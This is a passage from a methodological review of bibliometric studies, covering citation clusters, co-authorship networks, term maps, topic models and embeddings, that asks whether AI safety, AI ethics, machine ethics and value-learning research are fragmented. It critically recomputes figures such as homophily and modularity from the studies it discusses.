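| Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% |
| People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% |
| AI risk and the future of AI (not among the eight) | 1,268 | 41% |

The estimates have a stated margin of ten percentage points, but an appendix gives 56% instead of 81% for the second cluster, and 59% instead of 62% for the third. All four figures are above the 40% cut-off, so the inconsistency doesn't affect which clusters were kept.

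All three reward-learning clusters belonged to human–robot interaction. Their most-cited work was a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration by Brenna Argall and colleagues, and Ng and Russell's paper was in the top three. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning might fit awkwardly into AI safety, because much of the work seemed meant to make robots more responsive to individual users. They were also unsure whether to count imitation learning, in which a robot copies a behaviour without necessarily working out its purpose.

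Philosophical work on AI risk was in a separate, mixed cluster that the researchers noticed incidentally. The cluster contained discussions of superintelligence and the future of AI, some technical safety research, and papers on the philosophy of intelligence and on public attitudes. Its four most-cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the technical paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

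A citation map treats a rebuttal, a passing mention and a real intellectual debt in the same way. Many AI researchers are sceptical of Kurzweil's book, for example, so a citation to it may not signal agreement. Toner and Acharya suspect that a lot of papers cite Moravec only for his remark that tasks hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. ISKO's *science mapping*, an encyclopedia entry from the International Society for Knowledge Organization, adds that standard maps measure how strongly works are associated but do not show how they are related in meaning. This is a serious problem for measuring influence but less of one for measuring fragmentation, because a philosopher who attacks a reward-learning paper has presumably read it.

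CSET's map is weak evidence that the philosophy of AI risk and the engineering of reward learning had separated. It had nearly 2,000 clusters made up mostly of AI papers, with over 1.9 million papers in total, or about 950 per cluster. These clusters were small enough that reward learning alone was split across three of them. The study also can't be used to locate machine ethics, because none of its keywords mentioned ethics or morality, and its requirement that half the papers in a cluster be about AI would have removed any cluster that consisted mainly of philosophy.

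CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, before the study came out. The original clusters disappeared, so Toner and Acharya could give readers only the closest matches in the new version. The study's charts end around 2020, before human feedback became a standard way to train chatbots, so reward learning may look much less like robotics now.

ETO now hosts the map. In a 2024 review of prominent and fast-growing clusters in AI safety, ETO named data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (noticing inputs unlike the training data). It did not name reward learning or machine ethics, but the review listed only highlights, so either literature may still have its own cluster.

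According to ETO's *Documentation*, the map now has nearly 92,000 clusters, formed from both citations and text similarity. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* announced this hybrid method in 2025. Boyack and Klavans's results suggest that it should generally produce better clusters, but it makes the map less suitable for studying fragmentation. Two fields that cite each other but use different words could now end up in separate clusters because of their vocabulary, and nobody could tell from the clusters alone that this was the reason.

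### Where moral agents appear in studies of AI ethics

Three recent co-citation studies of neighbouring fields report no cluster devoted to artificial moral agents or value alignment, although both subjects appear in them less prominently.

Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025) made the largest citation map, in *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, from 6,084 Web of Science articles. The search required a form of "artificial intelligence" and a word beginning with "ethic" in the title, abstract or keywords. They considered adding "moral" as a search term but decided against it. A paper on value learning that never mentioned ethics would not be in the corpus, but it could still appear on the map if enough of the 6,084 articles cited it.

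The main clusters of co-cited documents were about algorithmic bias, generative AI and large language models. "Machine ethics" and "moral agency" appear together only in a separate keyword analysis, as part of a small cluster on AI ethics. Qiu and colleagues describe the articles in this cluster as examining, among other things, how to align AI with human values. They also found that the use of "machine ethics" as a keyword surged from 2017 to 2022. However, the classics of machine ethics did not form a co-citation cluster large or distinct enough for Qiu and colleagues to name.

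In their author map, Qiu and colleagues give each author a betweenness centrality, the share of shortest paths between other authors that pass through that person. Bostrom has 245 citations and a centrality of 0.81, while Russell has 212 citations and a centrality of 0.02. At first glance, one could take this to mean that Bostrom connects the different parts of AI ethics and that Russell, a founder of value learning, is on the edge.

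The same table lists "Mittelstadt B" with a centrality of 0.06 and "Mittelstadt Bd" with 0.73. Both are almost certainly the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, so his score depends on whether his middle initial was recorded. The study also treats all 245 citations of Bostrom as citations of *Superintelligence*, although an author count includes citations of all his work.

The high modularity of Qiu and colleagues' maps, 0.86 for both authors and documents, is weaker evidence of clear structure than they take it to be. The article reports 5,307 links among the 292 works in the document map, but this is probably a slip for 307, because the reported density (the share of possible links that exist) is 0.0072, which implies only about 306 links. That is barely one link per work, and very sparse maps score highly whether or not they contain real groups. For example, a chain of 100 points, each linked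 only to its neighbours, contains no groups but has a modularity of 0.81 when cut into ten equal pieces. The software's guideline that anything above 0.3 shows distinct communities is far too generous for a map this sparse.

Barreno-Alcalde, Delso-Vicente and Rivera-Heredia (2026), in *Algorithmic ethics in corporate contexts*, studied 1,437 publications on the ethics of algorithms in organisations. They used the cosine, kept all the links without pruning the weaker ones, and obtained a map of 873 works with 2,986 links. Its modularity was 0.73, which is more credible because the map has more than three links per work. The largest of the 12 clusters they report, with 108 works, is on algorithmic management, meaning software that supervises and evaluates workers. Others cover AI ethics, explainable AI, bias and robot journalism.

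The topics of moral agents and alignment come closest in a cluster of only seven works, which has the unhelpful automatic label "couplings". It includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which deals with badly specified objectives, and a 2016 article by Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz that questions whether imitating human moral judgement is a good test for a machine. The other members that Barreno-Alcalde and colleagues discuss are about AI's effects on institutions and the lack of oversight. The cluster is very slight evidence that the two topics are connected, because every publication in the corpus had to mention some aspect of business or organisations, and management researchers may cite these works together simply as early warnings about AI.

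This map also shows that co-citation lags behind publication. A third of the corpus, 477 publications, dates from 2025, but the cited works in the newest cluster, on generative AI, have a mean publication year of about 2022, and those in the robot journalism cluster date from around 2013. A connection that formed between two fields in 2024 would hardly be visible.

Steinerová and Ondrišová (2024), in *Information Ethics in Light of Bibliometric Analyses*, mapped information ethics, a smaller and older field that began with questions about libraries, privacy and access to information. They found 469 publications that used the exact phrase "information ethics". Of the 9,947 cited authors, they mapped the 41 with at least 15 citations. The map has four overlapping areas: library ethics, pioneers of computer ethics, the founders of information ethics, and work on privacy and the design of information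 systems. AI ethics appears on the map mainly through Luciano Floridi and Bernd Carsten Stahl.

That map has no area for moral agents or value alignment, but a threshold of 15 citations in such a small corpus would remove most specialists. Machine ethics may also be there under another heading. James Moor, who wrote a well-known 2006 article on machine ethics, appears among the pioneers of computer ethics. An author map shows him as a single point, so it can't separate his work on the two subjects.

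### Machine ethics and value learning

No published co-citation study appears to have directly compared machine ethics with value learning. The closest available evidence is a general classification of science by KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, which divides Web of Science publications into small classes nested inside larger ones. KTH's class pages don't explain the clustering method, but they rank the core articles in each class partly by how many other papers in the class they cite.

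An early 2017 version of KTH's classification had a class of 283 papers on machine ethics and another of 943 papers on imitation learning and learning from demonstration. The top-ranked core article in the second class was the survey by Argall and colleagues that also led CSET's reward-learning clusters. KTH placed this class under reinforcement learning. The two classes shared only the broadest level of the hierarchy, a group of nearly 3.9 million publications labelled with economics, education and psychology.

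Later that year, KTH put machine ethics, by then 316 papers, under engineering ethics and imitation learning, by then 1,067 papers, under robotics, so the two shared no class at any higher level. Neither was among the ten classes most closely related to the other, but both were closely related to the same class on human–robot interaction, which ranked fourth for machine ethics and third for imitation learning.

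This suggests a real gap in citations in 2017. But imitation learning is an imperfect stand-in for value learning, and the class's listed terms do not include inverse reinforcement learning. Machine ethics was also close to one part of alignment research. The top-ranked core article in the machine ethics class was a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence, and the class contained both papers in the database that used "AI safety" as a keyword. Any gap was probably between the philosophical work and robot learning, with early writing on AI safety on the philosophical side.

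The classification was not very stable either. An earlier version from KTH put machine ethics and the philosophy of information in one class of 345 papers, under business ethics. By early 2017 the larger class above machine ethics was information privacy, and later that year it was engineering ethics. By then the philosophy of information had its own class, which was the closest neighbour to machine ethics. This split within a few versions does not show that researchers had stopped reading each other's work.

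Missing data probably explains some of this instability. Only 20% of the references in the early 2017 machine ethics class were to publications in the database, compared with 42% for imitation learning. With an average of 34 references per paper, that leaves about seven usable references for each machine ethics paper and about 16 for each imitation learning paper. References to books, preprints and many conference papers are lost.

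Web of Science is also a poor place to look for work that combines the two fields. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" together with any of eight terms, including "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "value alignment". It treats these terms as interchangeable names for building ethical theories into machines. Of the 605 results, 158 came from the ACM Digital Library and 16 from Web of Science. Part of the difference may arise because some databases search papers' full text, but a map based on Web of Science could easily miss most papers that cite both literatures.

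Forum posts are harder still to include. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team alongside the company's ordinary papers. Journal databases seldom have records for such updates. A citation map can include a post if papers cite it, but it can't show how posts respond to one another. This omission probably makes value alignment look smaller, and possibly more isolated, than it is.

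A direct test is now possible. The ETO *Documentation* for its clusters dataset says the data are available on Zenodo, a public repository, so anyone could look up which clusters contain known papers on machine ethics and value learning. Those clusters also depend on wording, so a proper test would need to use the citations themselves, and *Mapping scientific communities at scale* warns that open citation data still need improvement. Researchers could take a list of papers from each field, count the citations between them in each direction, and divide each count by the number expected by chance. They should repeat the count without textbooks and long surveys.

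A count of citations between machine ethics and value learning would need a comparison, because the expected number depends on what else is on the map. Almost any two areas of AI would seem close on a map of all of science. It would be more useful to test whether papers in machine ethics and value learning cite each other less than papers in similar pairs of fields do, such as machine ethics and robot ethics, or value learning and robustness.

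## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller compared collaborations between AI safety and AI ethics researchers with what chance would produce. They report that over four in five collaborations stay within one of the two communities, and that the links between the communities depend on a few well-connected people. Their own tables suggest that the separation is real but smaller than they report, and give little reason to think that the links are unusually fragile. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for citations between machine ethics and value learning.

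### Building the network

In a co-authorship network, each point is a researcher, and a link joins two people who have written at least one paper together. A paper with four authors creates six links, and one with twenty creates 190. These networks are built from author names, which don't reliably identify people. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built each network twice, once merging everybody with the same surname and first initial, and once treating each different set of initials as a different person. For biomedicine, the two versions had about 1.09 million and 1.52 million authors. One T. Suzuki appeared to have published 1,697 papers in five years, and was probably several people. In a study of links between communities, a merged name like this could be mistaken for a researcher who plays an important part in connecting them.

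Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics, which had 20,690 authors. Dropping everyone with only one paper left 4,564 authors. They also built a second network of papers, linking any two that share an author.

Studies of co-authorship between the two fields use three main measures. Homophily is the share of co-authorship links that join members of the same group. Shortest path length is the smallest number of links that lead from one person to another. Bridge concentration is the share of shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors that pass through the top 1% or 5% of authors.

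These figures are hard to interpret without a chance level, so Roytburg and Miller compare them with two null models, each run 1,000 times. One keeps every link in place and shuffles the labels, so that a safety author may become an ethics author. If this hardly changes a measure, the measure depends little on the labels. The other keeps the labels and rewires the links, like the null model used for modularity. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which takes two links, say Ann–Bob and Carla–Dev, and swaps partners to get Ann–Dev and Carla–Bob, provided neither of those links already exists. The swaps don't change anyone's number of co-authors, so a pattern that survives them may exist only because some people have many co-authors.

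Comparison with a rewired network is an easy test to pass, however, because rewiring also breaks up teams. In a real network, each paper links all its authors to one another. Newman found that this effect explains only about half of the tendency for a person's co-authors to be linked to each other, and suspected that shared institutions and social circles explain much of the rest. Almost any label that colleagues share, such as the city they work in, would probably show more homophily in a real network than in a rewired one.

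The choice of controls can affect whether a study finds homophily. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) measured homophily in computer science against a random baseline that accounted for each person's number of links. It found strong racial homophily among White, East Asian and Indian researchers, but not the gender homophily that some earlier studies had reported among men. It suggests that better controls may be one reason for the difference.

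### How much of the 83.1% is chance?

Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% among authors and 71.2% among papers. The natural mistake is to compare these figures with zero. Their network has 1,233 authors who work purely on safety and 1,003 who work purely on ethics. If these people chose their partners at random, the share of links within a group would be about

(1,233 / 2,236)² + (1,003 / 2,236)² = 0.304 + 0.201 = 50.5%

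Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines an assortativity coefficient that corrects for this:

r = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.831 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.66

The coefficient is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete separation. For comparison, Newman calculated 0.62 for race among sexual partners in San Francisco in 1992. A value of 0.66 would therefore mean that safety and ethics researchers tend very strongly to co-author within their own group.

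But this calculation leaves out the 2,328 "mixed" authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. An author is pure only if all of their papers are, so one keyword from the other field's list is enough to make somebody mixed. Only 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed, which suggests that many people look specialised in this corpus mainly because they have written so little in it.

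The article doesn't say what happened to mixed authors in the homophily calculation, but its percentages give a good deal away. It reports that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety author, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author, stay within the group. Oddly, the overall figure of 83.1% is higher than both. This can happen because a link between the groups counts against each of them separately, but only once in the total. Suppose that there are 100 such links, along with 277 links between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors:

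- Safety: 277 / 377 = 73.5%
- Ethics: 214 / 314 = 68.2%
- Overall: 491 / 591 = 83.1%

The same arithmetic reproduces all ten rows of homophily figures in the article, five for authors and five for papers, to within rounding. The article's calculation must therefore have used only two groups, with no links to a third.

The homophily calculation must have assigned at least some mixed authors to safety or ethics, perhaps according to which keywords they used more, because about one link in six crosses between the groups. If it had included only pure authors, homophily would be 100% by definition. A paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would be on both their records, so it would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords, which is impossible.

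The headline figure of 83.1% is the share of collaborations between people who fall on the same side of a dividing line, although Roytburg and Miller describe them as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field. If the line is at 50%, two people who each have 60% safety keywords and 40% ethics keywords count as a safety–safety pair, even though both publish on ethics.

A more serious problem is that authors get their labels from their papers, so co-authors will tend to get the same label even if fields have no influence on who works with whom. If each paper were labelled by a coin toss and each author given the label that most of their papers have, two people with three papers each, one of them joint, would get the same label 62.5% of the time. With two joint papers, the figure would be 75%. The true chance level for the author network is therefore higher than 50.5%,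 though the published figures don't show by how much. Shuffling the authors' labels can't correct for this, because it destroys the connection between sharing a paper and sharing a label. A better null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

The paper network avoids this problem because each paper gets its label from its own keywords, so its homophily of 71.2% is more reliable. Strictly, the chance level should use each group's share of link ends instead of its share of members, since some papers have far more links than others. This hardly matters for authors. Safety authors in the example above have 2 × 277 + 100 = 654 of the 1,182 link ends, which gives a chance level of 50.6%. The same steps give papers a chance level of 52.2% and an assortativity of about 0.40.

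Researchers tend to stay in one field from paper to paper, but much less than the headline suggests. Even the 0.40 figure depends on Roytburg and Miller's broad definition of safety, which includes robustness and explainability. Most researchers specialise, so some homophily is normal for any two subjects. It would help to compare this figure with those for other pairs of topics at the same conferences, such as computer vision and language processing.

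### Distance and fragile bridges

Safety and ethics authors are slightly less closely connected through co-authorship than would be expected by chance. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are linked by a path of at most five hops in the co-authorship network, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. They take this as evidence that the network's structure impedes collaboration.

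The figures for pairs within each community make this less convincing. Within five hops, 23.6% of safety pairs are connected, but only 15.0% of ethics pairs are. By this measure, ethics authors are slightly closer to safety authors than to one another. Within seven hops, 33.8% of cross-group pairs are connected, compared with an average of 34.8% within the groups, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

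The chance figure of 21.5% is also suspiciously high. With only two labels, shuffling would give an expected figure equal to the average for all pairs, about 18.6% for groups of 1,233 and 1,003 people. The most likely explanation is that the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who have probably written more papers and so have more links. In that case, a fairer comparison would leave a gap of less than two percentage points.

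The claim that the bridges between the two communities are fragile is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities run through the top 1% of authors, and 88.1% through the top 5%. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridges to 5% of papers, but the table counts authors. They then removed the authors with the most links and measured the shares again.

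| Authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 1%, shuffled labels | Top 1%, rewired links | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, shuffled labels | Top 5%, rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
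| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, 52.9% of the paths still run through the top 1%, so most of the concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics. In any network where a few people have very many co-authors, a large share of the paths between strangers will run through those few. The real network is much more concentrated than the rewired one, but teams may explain the difference, since rewiring breaks them up.

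The table contradicts Roytburg and Miller's claim that connectivity drops far faster in the real network than in the null models. The fall to 0.0% that they emphasize after removing 100 authors occurs in all three networks. After 200 removals, the share carried by the top 5% has fallen by 42% in the real network, 45% with shuffled labels and 76% with rewired links. By this measure, the real network is the most robust of the three.

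An exact zero in every network looks like an artifact of the measure. One per cent of 4,564 authors is about 46 people. If the study tracked the same 46 people throughout, removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removed them all, so no remaining path could run through them. The shares also don't show whether safety and ethics authors became disconnected. Paths that used to run through a few hubs may now run through many other people, which would make the network less dependent on those hubs. Counting how many cross-group pairs still have any path between them after the removals would test fragility directly.

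Another result gives the claim some support. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most links, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so well-connected authors supply more than their share of the links between the communities. But those 400 authors are 9% of the network, and removing the first 100 raised homophily by less than three percentage points.

### A network of 200 safety papers

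*What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by two social science PhD students, seems to show the opposite. They collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single component, which means that a chain of co-authors links any two of them. University and company researchers form distinct clusters, connected by people who have worked in both. Fewer than 10% of the authors list different affiliations on different papers, but they make up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other authors that run through a person.

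The students also built a network of institutions, with an assortativity of 0.087. The post doesn't specify which characteristic this is based on, but the argument only makes sense if it is institution type, such as university or company. On that reading, institutions work with others of their own type hardly more often than chance would predict. The post describes AI safety as a "trading zone", where different kinds of organisations exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an August 2026 conference abstract that apparently comes from the same project, takes a similar view.

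A single large component is unremarkable, since research described in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found that one forms in many fields as they develop. In most of the databases Newman studied, the largest component held 80% to 90% of authors, but it held only 57% in a computer science database with patchy coverage.

The low assortativity is also weaker evidence of mixing between types of institution than it seems, because a network of institutions contains no links from papers written entirely inside one institution. Even if Anthropic wrote nearly all its papers alone, the coefficient would still be close to zero if its few outside partners were of various types. The post finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produce the most papers but are much less central than elite universities, and takes this as a sign that the three companies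 are insular.

The main criticism of the post is its choice of papers. The students started from landmark papers, added others they found on social media, on the forums and by searching for prominent researchers, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. A commenter, josh l, called 200 papers "a narrow base" and objected that the selection depends on what a few groups regard as the canon. Searching by researcher is a particular problem because it brings in several papers by the same people, which helps to join the network into one piece.

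Another commenter pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows often have mentors from other institutions and may give their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of the people who chose it. The students had considered choosing papers by keyword, but feared that this would misrepresent such a fragmented field. They plan to compare their results with a larger collection.

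The post also makes a small error in weighting co-authorship links. It gives each link from a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1) and attributes this formula to Newman. According to *Scientific success from the perspective of the strength of weak ties* (2021), Newman's weight varies with 1/(n − 1), because authors are assumed to divide their time among their collaborators. On a paper with 101 authors, each person's links would add up to 1 with Newman's formula and to 10 with the post's, so large teams count for more than they should. This may affect which researchers look important, but it doesn't affect who belongs to the main component.

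Both accounts can be right. Roytburg and Miller group people by field, while the post groups institutions by type and covers only safety papers. A safety researcher at a university may work with a safety researcher at a company and never with anyone in AI ethics. A network can also be connected and still be strongly sorted, because a single link is enough to join two components. In the example with 591 links, 100 cross between the groups, far more than are needed to connect them, and homophily is still 83.1%.

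### Reading without collaborating

Two people can know each other's work well without writing a paper together. Newman gives the example of Duncan Watts and Laszlo Barabási, who both studied social networks and were well acquainted. The shortest co-authorship paths between them ran through other people, and one link came from a paper on spin glasses, a physics topic that has little to do with social networks.

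Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give some idea of how much cross-field reading a co-authorship network could miss. They used a language model to analyze the full text of over 3,500 papers and found that 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field at least once. The model also rated how far each paper engages with the other field's positions and combines the concerns of both. On these ratings, 95.4% of papers scored low on both counts and only 59 papers scored high on both, so most of the references are passing mentions.

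Ethics papers were also more likely to reject the other field's framing outright (about 1.5%, compared with 0.3% of safety papers). Such criticism is still a form of influence, but it would seldom lead to a joint paper.

Of the 59 papers that combine the fields, about 31% deal with normative and moral reasoning and 25% with reward modelling, compared with about 10% each among the papers that scored low on both counts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that value alignment is where safety and ethics meet most directly. If so, the two communities may be less divided on questions about moral values than they are overall. The evidence is thin, though, because the ratings are somewhat subjective. The researchers' own scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons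 and changed some of their scores.

None of these studies shows whether machine ethics belongs with AI safety or AI ethics. In Roytburg and Miller's data, a paper that matched only the keyword "machine ethics" would count as pure ethics, even if its authors worked closely with alignment researchers. The published totals don't separate such papers from work on fairness or privacy. The data and code are public, so someone could label machine ethics papers separately and count how often their authors write with researchers in each community. The count would cover only people with at least two papers at these conferences since 2020, which probably leaves out most of the philosophers in the field.

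## Term maps, topic models and embeddings

Citation maps and co-authorship networks don't use the text of papers. Word-based methods compare the text, so they can put a forum post with no reference list, or a book by a philosopher who always writes alone, on the same map as a conference paper. Researchers using these methods mostly count which terms appear together, fit topic models, or cluster embeddings of the texts.

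### Terms that appear together

A term map, or co-word map, links two terms when they appear in the same title or abstract. Common terms often appear together by accident, so the software corrects for how common each term is. A simple way is to compare the count with the number expected by chance:

expected number = c_i × c_j / N

Here c_i and c_j are the numbers of documents that contain each term, and N is the total number of documents. If "moral agent" appears in 40 of 1,000 abstracts and "responsibility" in 100, the two would appear together by chance in 40 × 100 / 1,000 = 4 abstracts. If 20 abstracts contain both, the terms occur together five times as often as expected. The software places such terms close together and then groups terms into clusters, much as it does with citations.

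The first term map of computer and information ethics came out in 2011 and covered 2003 to 2009, before there was much research on value alignment. The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 1,027 articles and found 1,368 noun phrases that occurred at least six times. They discarded 661 of these by hand as uninformative and used an automatic method to choose 400 of the remaining 707. The 400 terms formed three clusters, centred on privacy, ethics and the internet. The researchers also tried more clusters but found three the easiest to interpret.

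"Moral agent", "moral agency" and "artificial agent" formed a small, isolated group within the ethics cluster. This suggests that work on artificial moral agents already had its own vocabulary, even among people who studied the ethics of computing. But the map's makers warned that its broad areas were much more reliable than the positions of single terms. Their corpus also included no machine learning venues, so the map can't show how much this vocabulary differed from that of reward learning.

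The map also separated "privacy" from "data protection", which it placed with "personal data" in another isolated group. This is probably because American authors tend to write about privacy and European authors about data protection when they discuss the handling of personal information. If so, the map splits much the same problem into two subjects because it has two names. The researchers offered this as a possible explanation and did not test it against the authors' countries.

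Term maps are prone to separating synonyms. An author who uses "data protection" in an abstract has little need for "privacy" as well, so two synonyms may appear together less often than two unrelated words. If both terms often appear with "consent", the software partly corrects for this by pulling both towards "consent" and so towards each other. This helps within a field, where people share most of their other words, but does little for two fields whose vocabularies differ throughout.

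Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used the same software, VOSviewer, to map the titles and abstracts in their review of AI safety. Their map has four clusters. The largest is about AI systems in relation to people and society, including trust, accountability and safety assurance. The others cover the safe control of agents in uncertain environments, machine learning methods such as neural networks and random forests, and cybersecurity. They take the map as a strong reason to see AI safety as a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. But they searched for words such as "safe" and "robust", which engineers have used about machines for decades, so the search terms may have created much of the apparent continuity with that older work.

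### Topics as mixtures of words

A topic model looks for groups of words that tend to turn up in the same documents. The classic one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. LDA starts from an imaginary account of how documents come about:

1. For each topic, draw a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
2. For each document, draw the share that each topic has in it.
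3. For each word in the document, pick a topic at random according to those shares, and then pick a word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

The draws in the first two steps come from Dirichlet distributions, which produce sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The account is useful, even though authors don't write this way, because an algorithm can work backwards from the actual documents, searching for topics and shares that would make them likely.

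Suppose a collection of abstracts about moral agents and reward functions uses only five words, and the algorithm finds two topics. The algorithm doesn't name the topics, so a researcher has to read the most likely words in each and label it.

| Word | "Moral agency" topic | "Reward learning" topic |
|---|---|---|
| moral | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| duty | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| agent | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| reward | 0.03 | 0.40 |
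| policy | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Take an abstract that is 80% moral agency and 20% reward learning. The probability that any given word in it is "reward" is

0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.024 + 0.080 = 0.104

If "reward" appears, the probability that it came from the reward learning topic is 0.080 / 0.104, or about 77%, even though that topic makes up only a fifth of the abstract. The word "agent" is equally likely under both topics, so for it the probability stays at 20%.

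"Agent" has different meanings in the two literatures. A moral agent is usually something responsible for its acts, while an agent in reinforcement learning is any program that chooses actions. LDA can assign the two uses to different topics if the other words in the abstracts differ enough, but its output does not show that the meaning has changed.

The reverse problem, in which papers express similar ideas in different words, is worse for a study of fragmentation. One abstract might read "An artificial moral agent can learn its duties by watching virtuous people", and another "We recover a reward function from expert demonstrations and use it to train a policy". Both are about learning good conduct from good examples, but they have no important word in common. LDA will put them in different topics unless enough other documents mix the two vocabularies. The separation between topics therefore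 depends on how rarely authors use both sets of words, and may have little to do with how different their ideas are.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) applies a related method to research on alignment. The method gives each word or two-word phrase in an abstract a weight, which is high if that abstract uses it often and few others use it. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds a small number of topics that, added together in different proportions, approximately reproduce the weights. Including two-word phrases makes sense here because "moral agent" and "reward function" carry much more information than their separate words.

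The factorisation describes each paper as a mixture of topics, as LDA does, but the study then assigns each paper only to its strongest topic. A paper that was 51% moral agency and 49% reward learning would count entirely as moral agency. This is harmless for summarising a field's main themes, but it is a bad way to measure fragmentation because it hides the papers most likely to connect two literatures.

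The study classifies 206 of the 497 alignment papers in its corpus as purely technical and 291 as sociotechnical, meaning they also deal with people and institutions. Annotators labelled papers by alignment target, which is whatever the system is supposed to align with. They found no clear target in 69 papers and labelled another 62 "safety".

### Embeddings and clusters

An embedding model learns from a large amount of text to turn other texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. An abstract about doctors can therefore get a similar list to one about physicians, which lets researchers match some synonyms that a term map would treat as unrelated.

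In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used embeddings to make an early map of the field. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. A model called SPECTER converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers. Forum posts don't always have an abstract, so the team used their first two to five paragraphs instead. They then divided the texts into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres so that texts lie as close as possible to the nearest one.

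| Cluster | Subject | Texts | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal groundwork | 988 | Forum |
| Value alignment | Finding out what people prefer and stopping AI systems from acting against it | 670 | Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | arXiv |
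| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | Forum |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of posts and papers, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference. They chose each cluster's label after looking at who had written the most in it, then compared the labels with the most common words.

Academic research on learning human values seems to be mainly in the "agent alignment" cluster, with forum discussion of the same problem in the "value alignment" cluster. Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel are among the most prolific authors in the agent alignment cluster. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell, they wrote the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot helps a person while trying to work out what that person wants. Stuart Armstrong is the most prolific author in both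 the value alignment and foundations clusters.

This division could reflect a real difference in ideas, since the forum posts tend to be more theoretical, or a difference in form, since the opening paragraphs of a post don't read like an abstract. The map can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show a gradual transition between the forum and arXiv.

SPECTER's developers also trained it on citations, so that papers linked by citation would tend to lie close together. If a SPECTER map and a citation map both show a gap between two fields, the second map adds less evidence for the gap than an independent map would.

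Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the number of clusters was partly subjective. They plotted the distance from the texts to their nearest cluster centre for different numbers of clusters. This distance generally keeps falling as the number rises, so researchers look for the point where the improvement slows down. K-means will also divide data into five clusters when set to do so, even if the data contain no natural groups.

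Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers from their embeddings. They tested whether it could distinguish the arXiv papers in their collection from other papers that these had cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means it would score a random alignment paper above a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was hard because the cited papers were often on neighbouring subjects, but the result is still modest. The team then used the classifier to add 4,621 papers from arXiv's AI section, more than six times the original number. They found that alignment papers on arXiv were increasing as rapidly as forum posts, but this conclusion depends heavily on the classifier.

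Machine ethics was unlikely to form a cluster on this map because most of the arXiv papers came from existing bibliographies of alignment research.

### Newer tools

Many recent studies use the package BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst described in 2022. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) explains the steps. A language model turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. One algorithm compresses these lists, another finds dense groups of documents, and a formula picks out words that are unusually common in each group.

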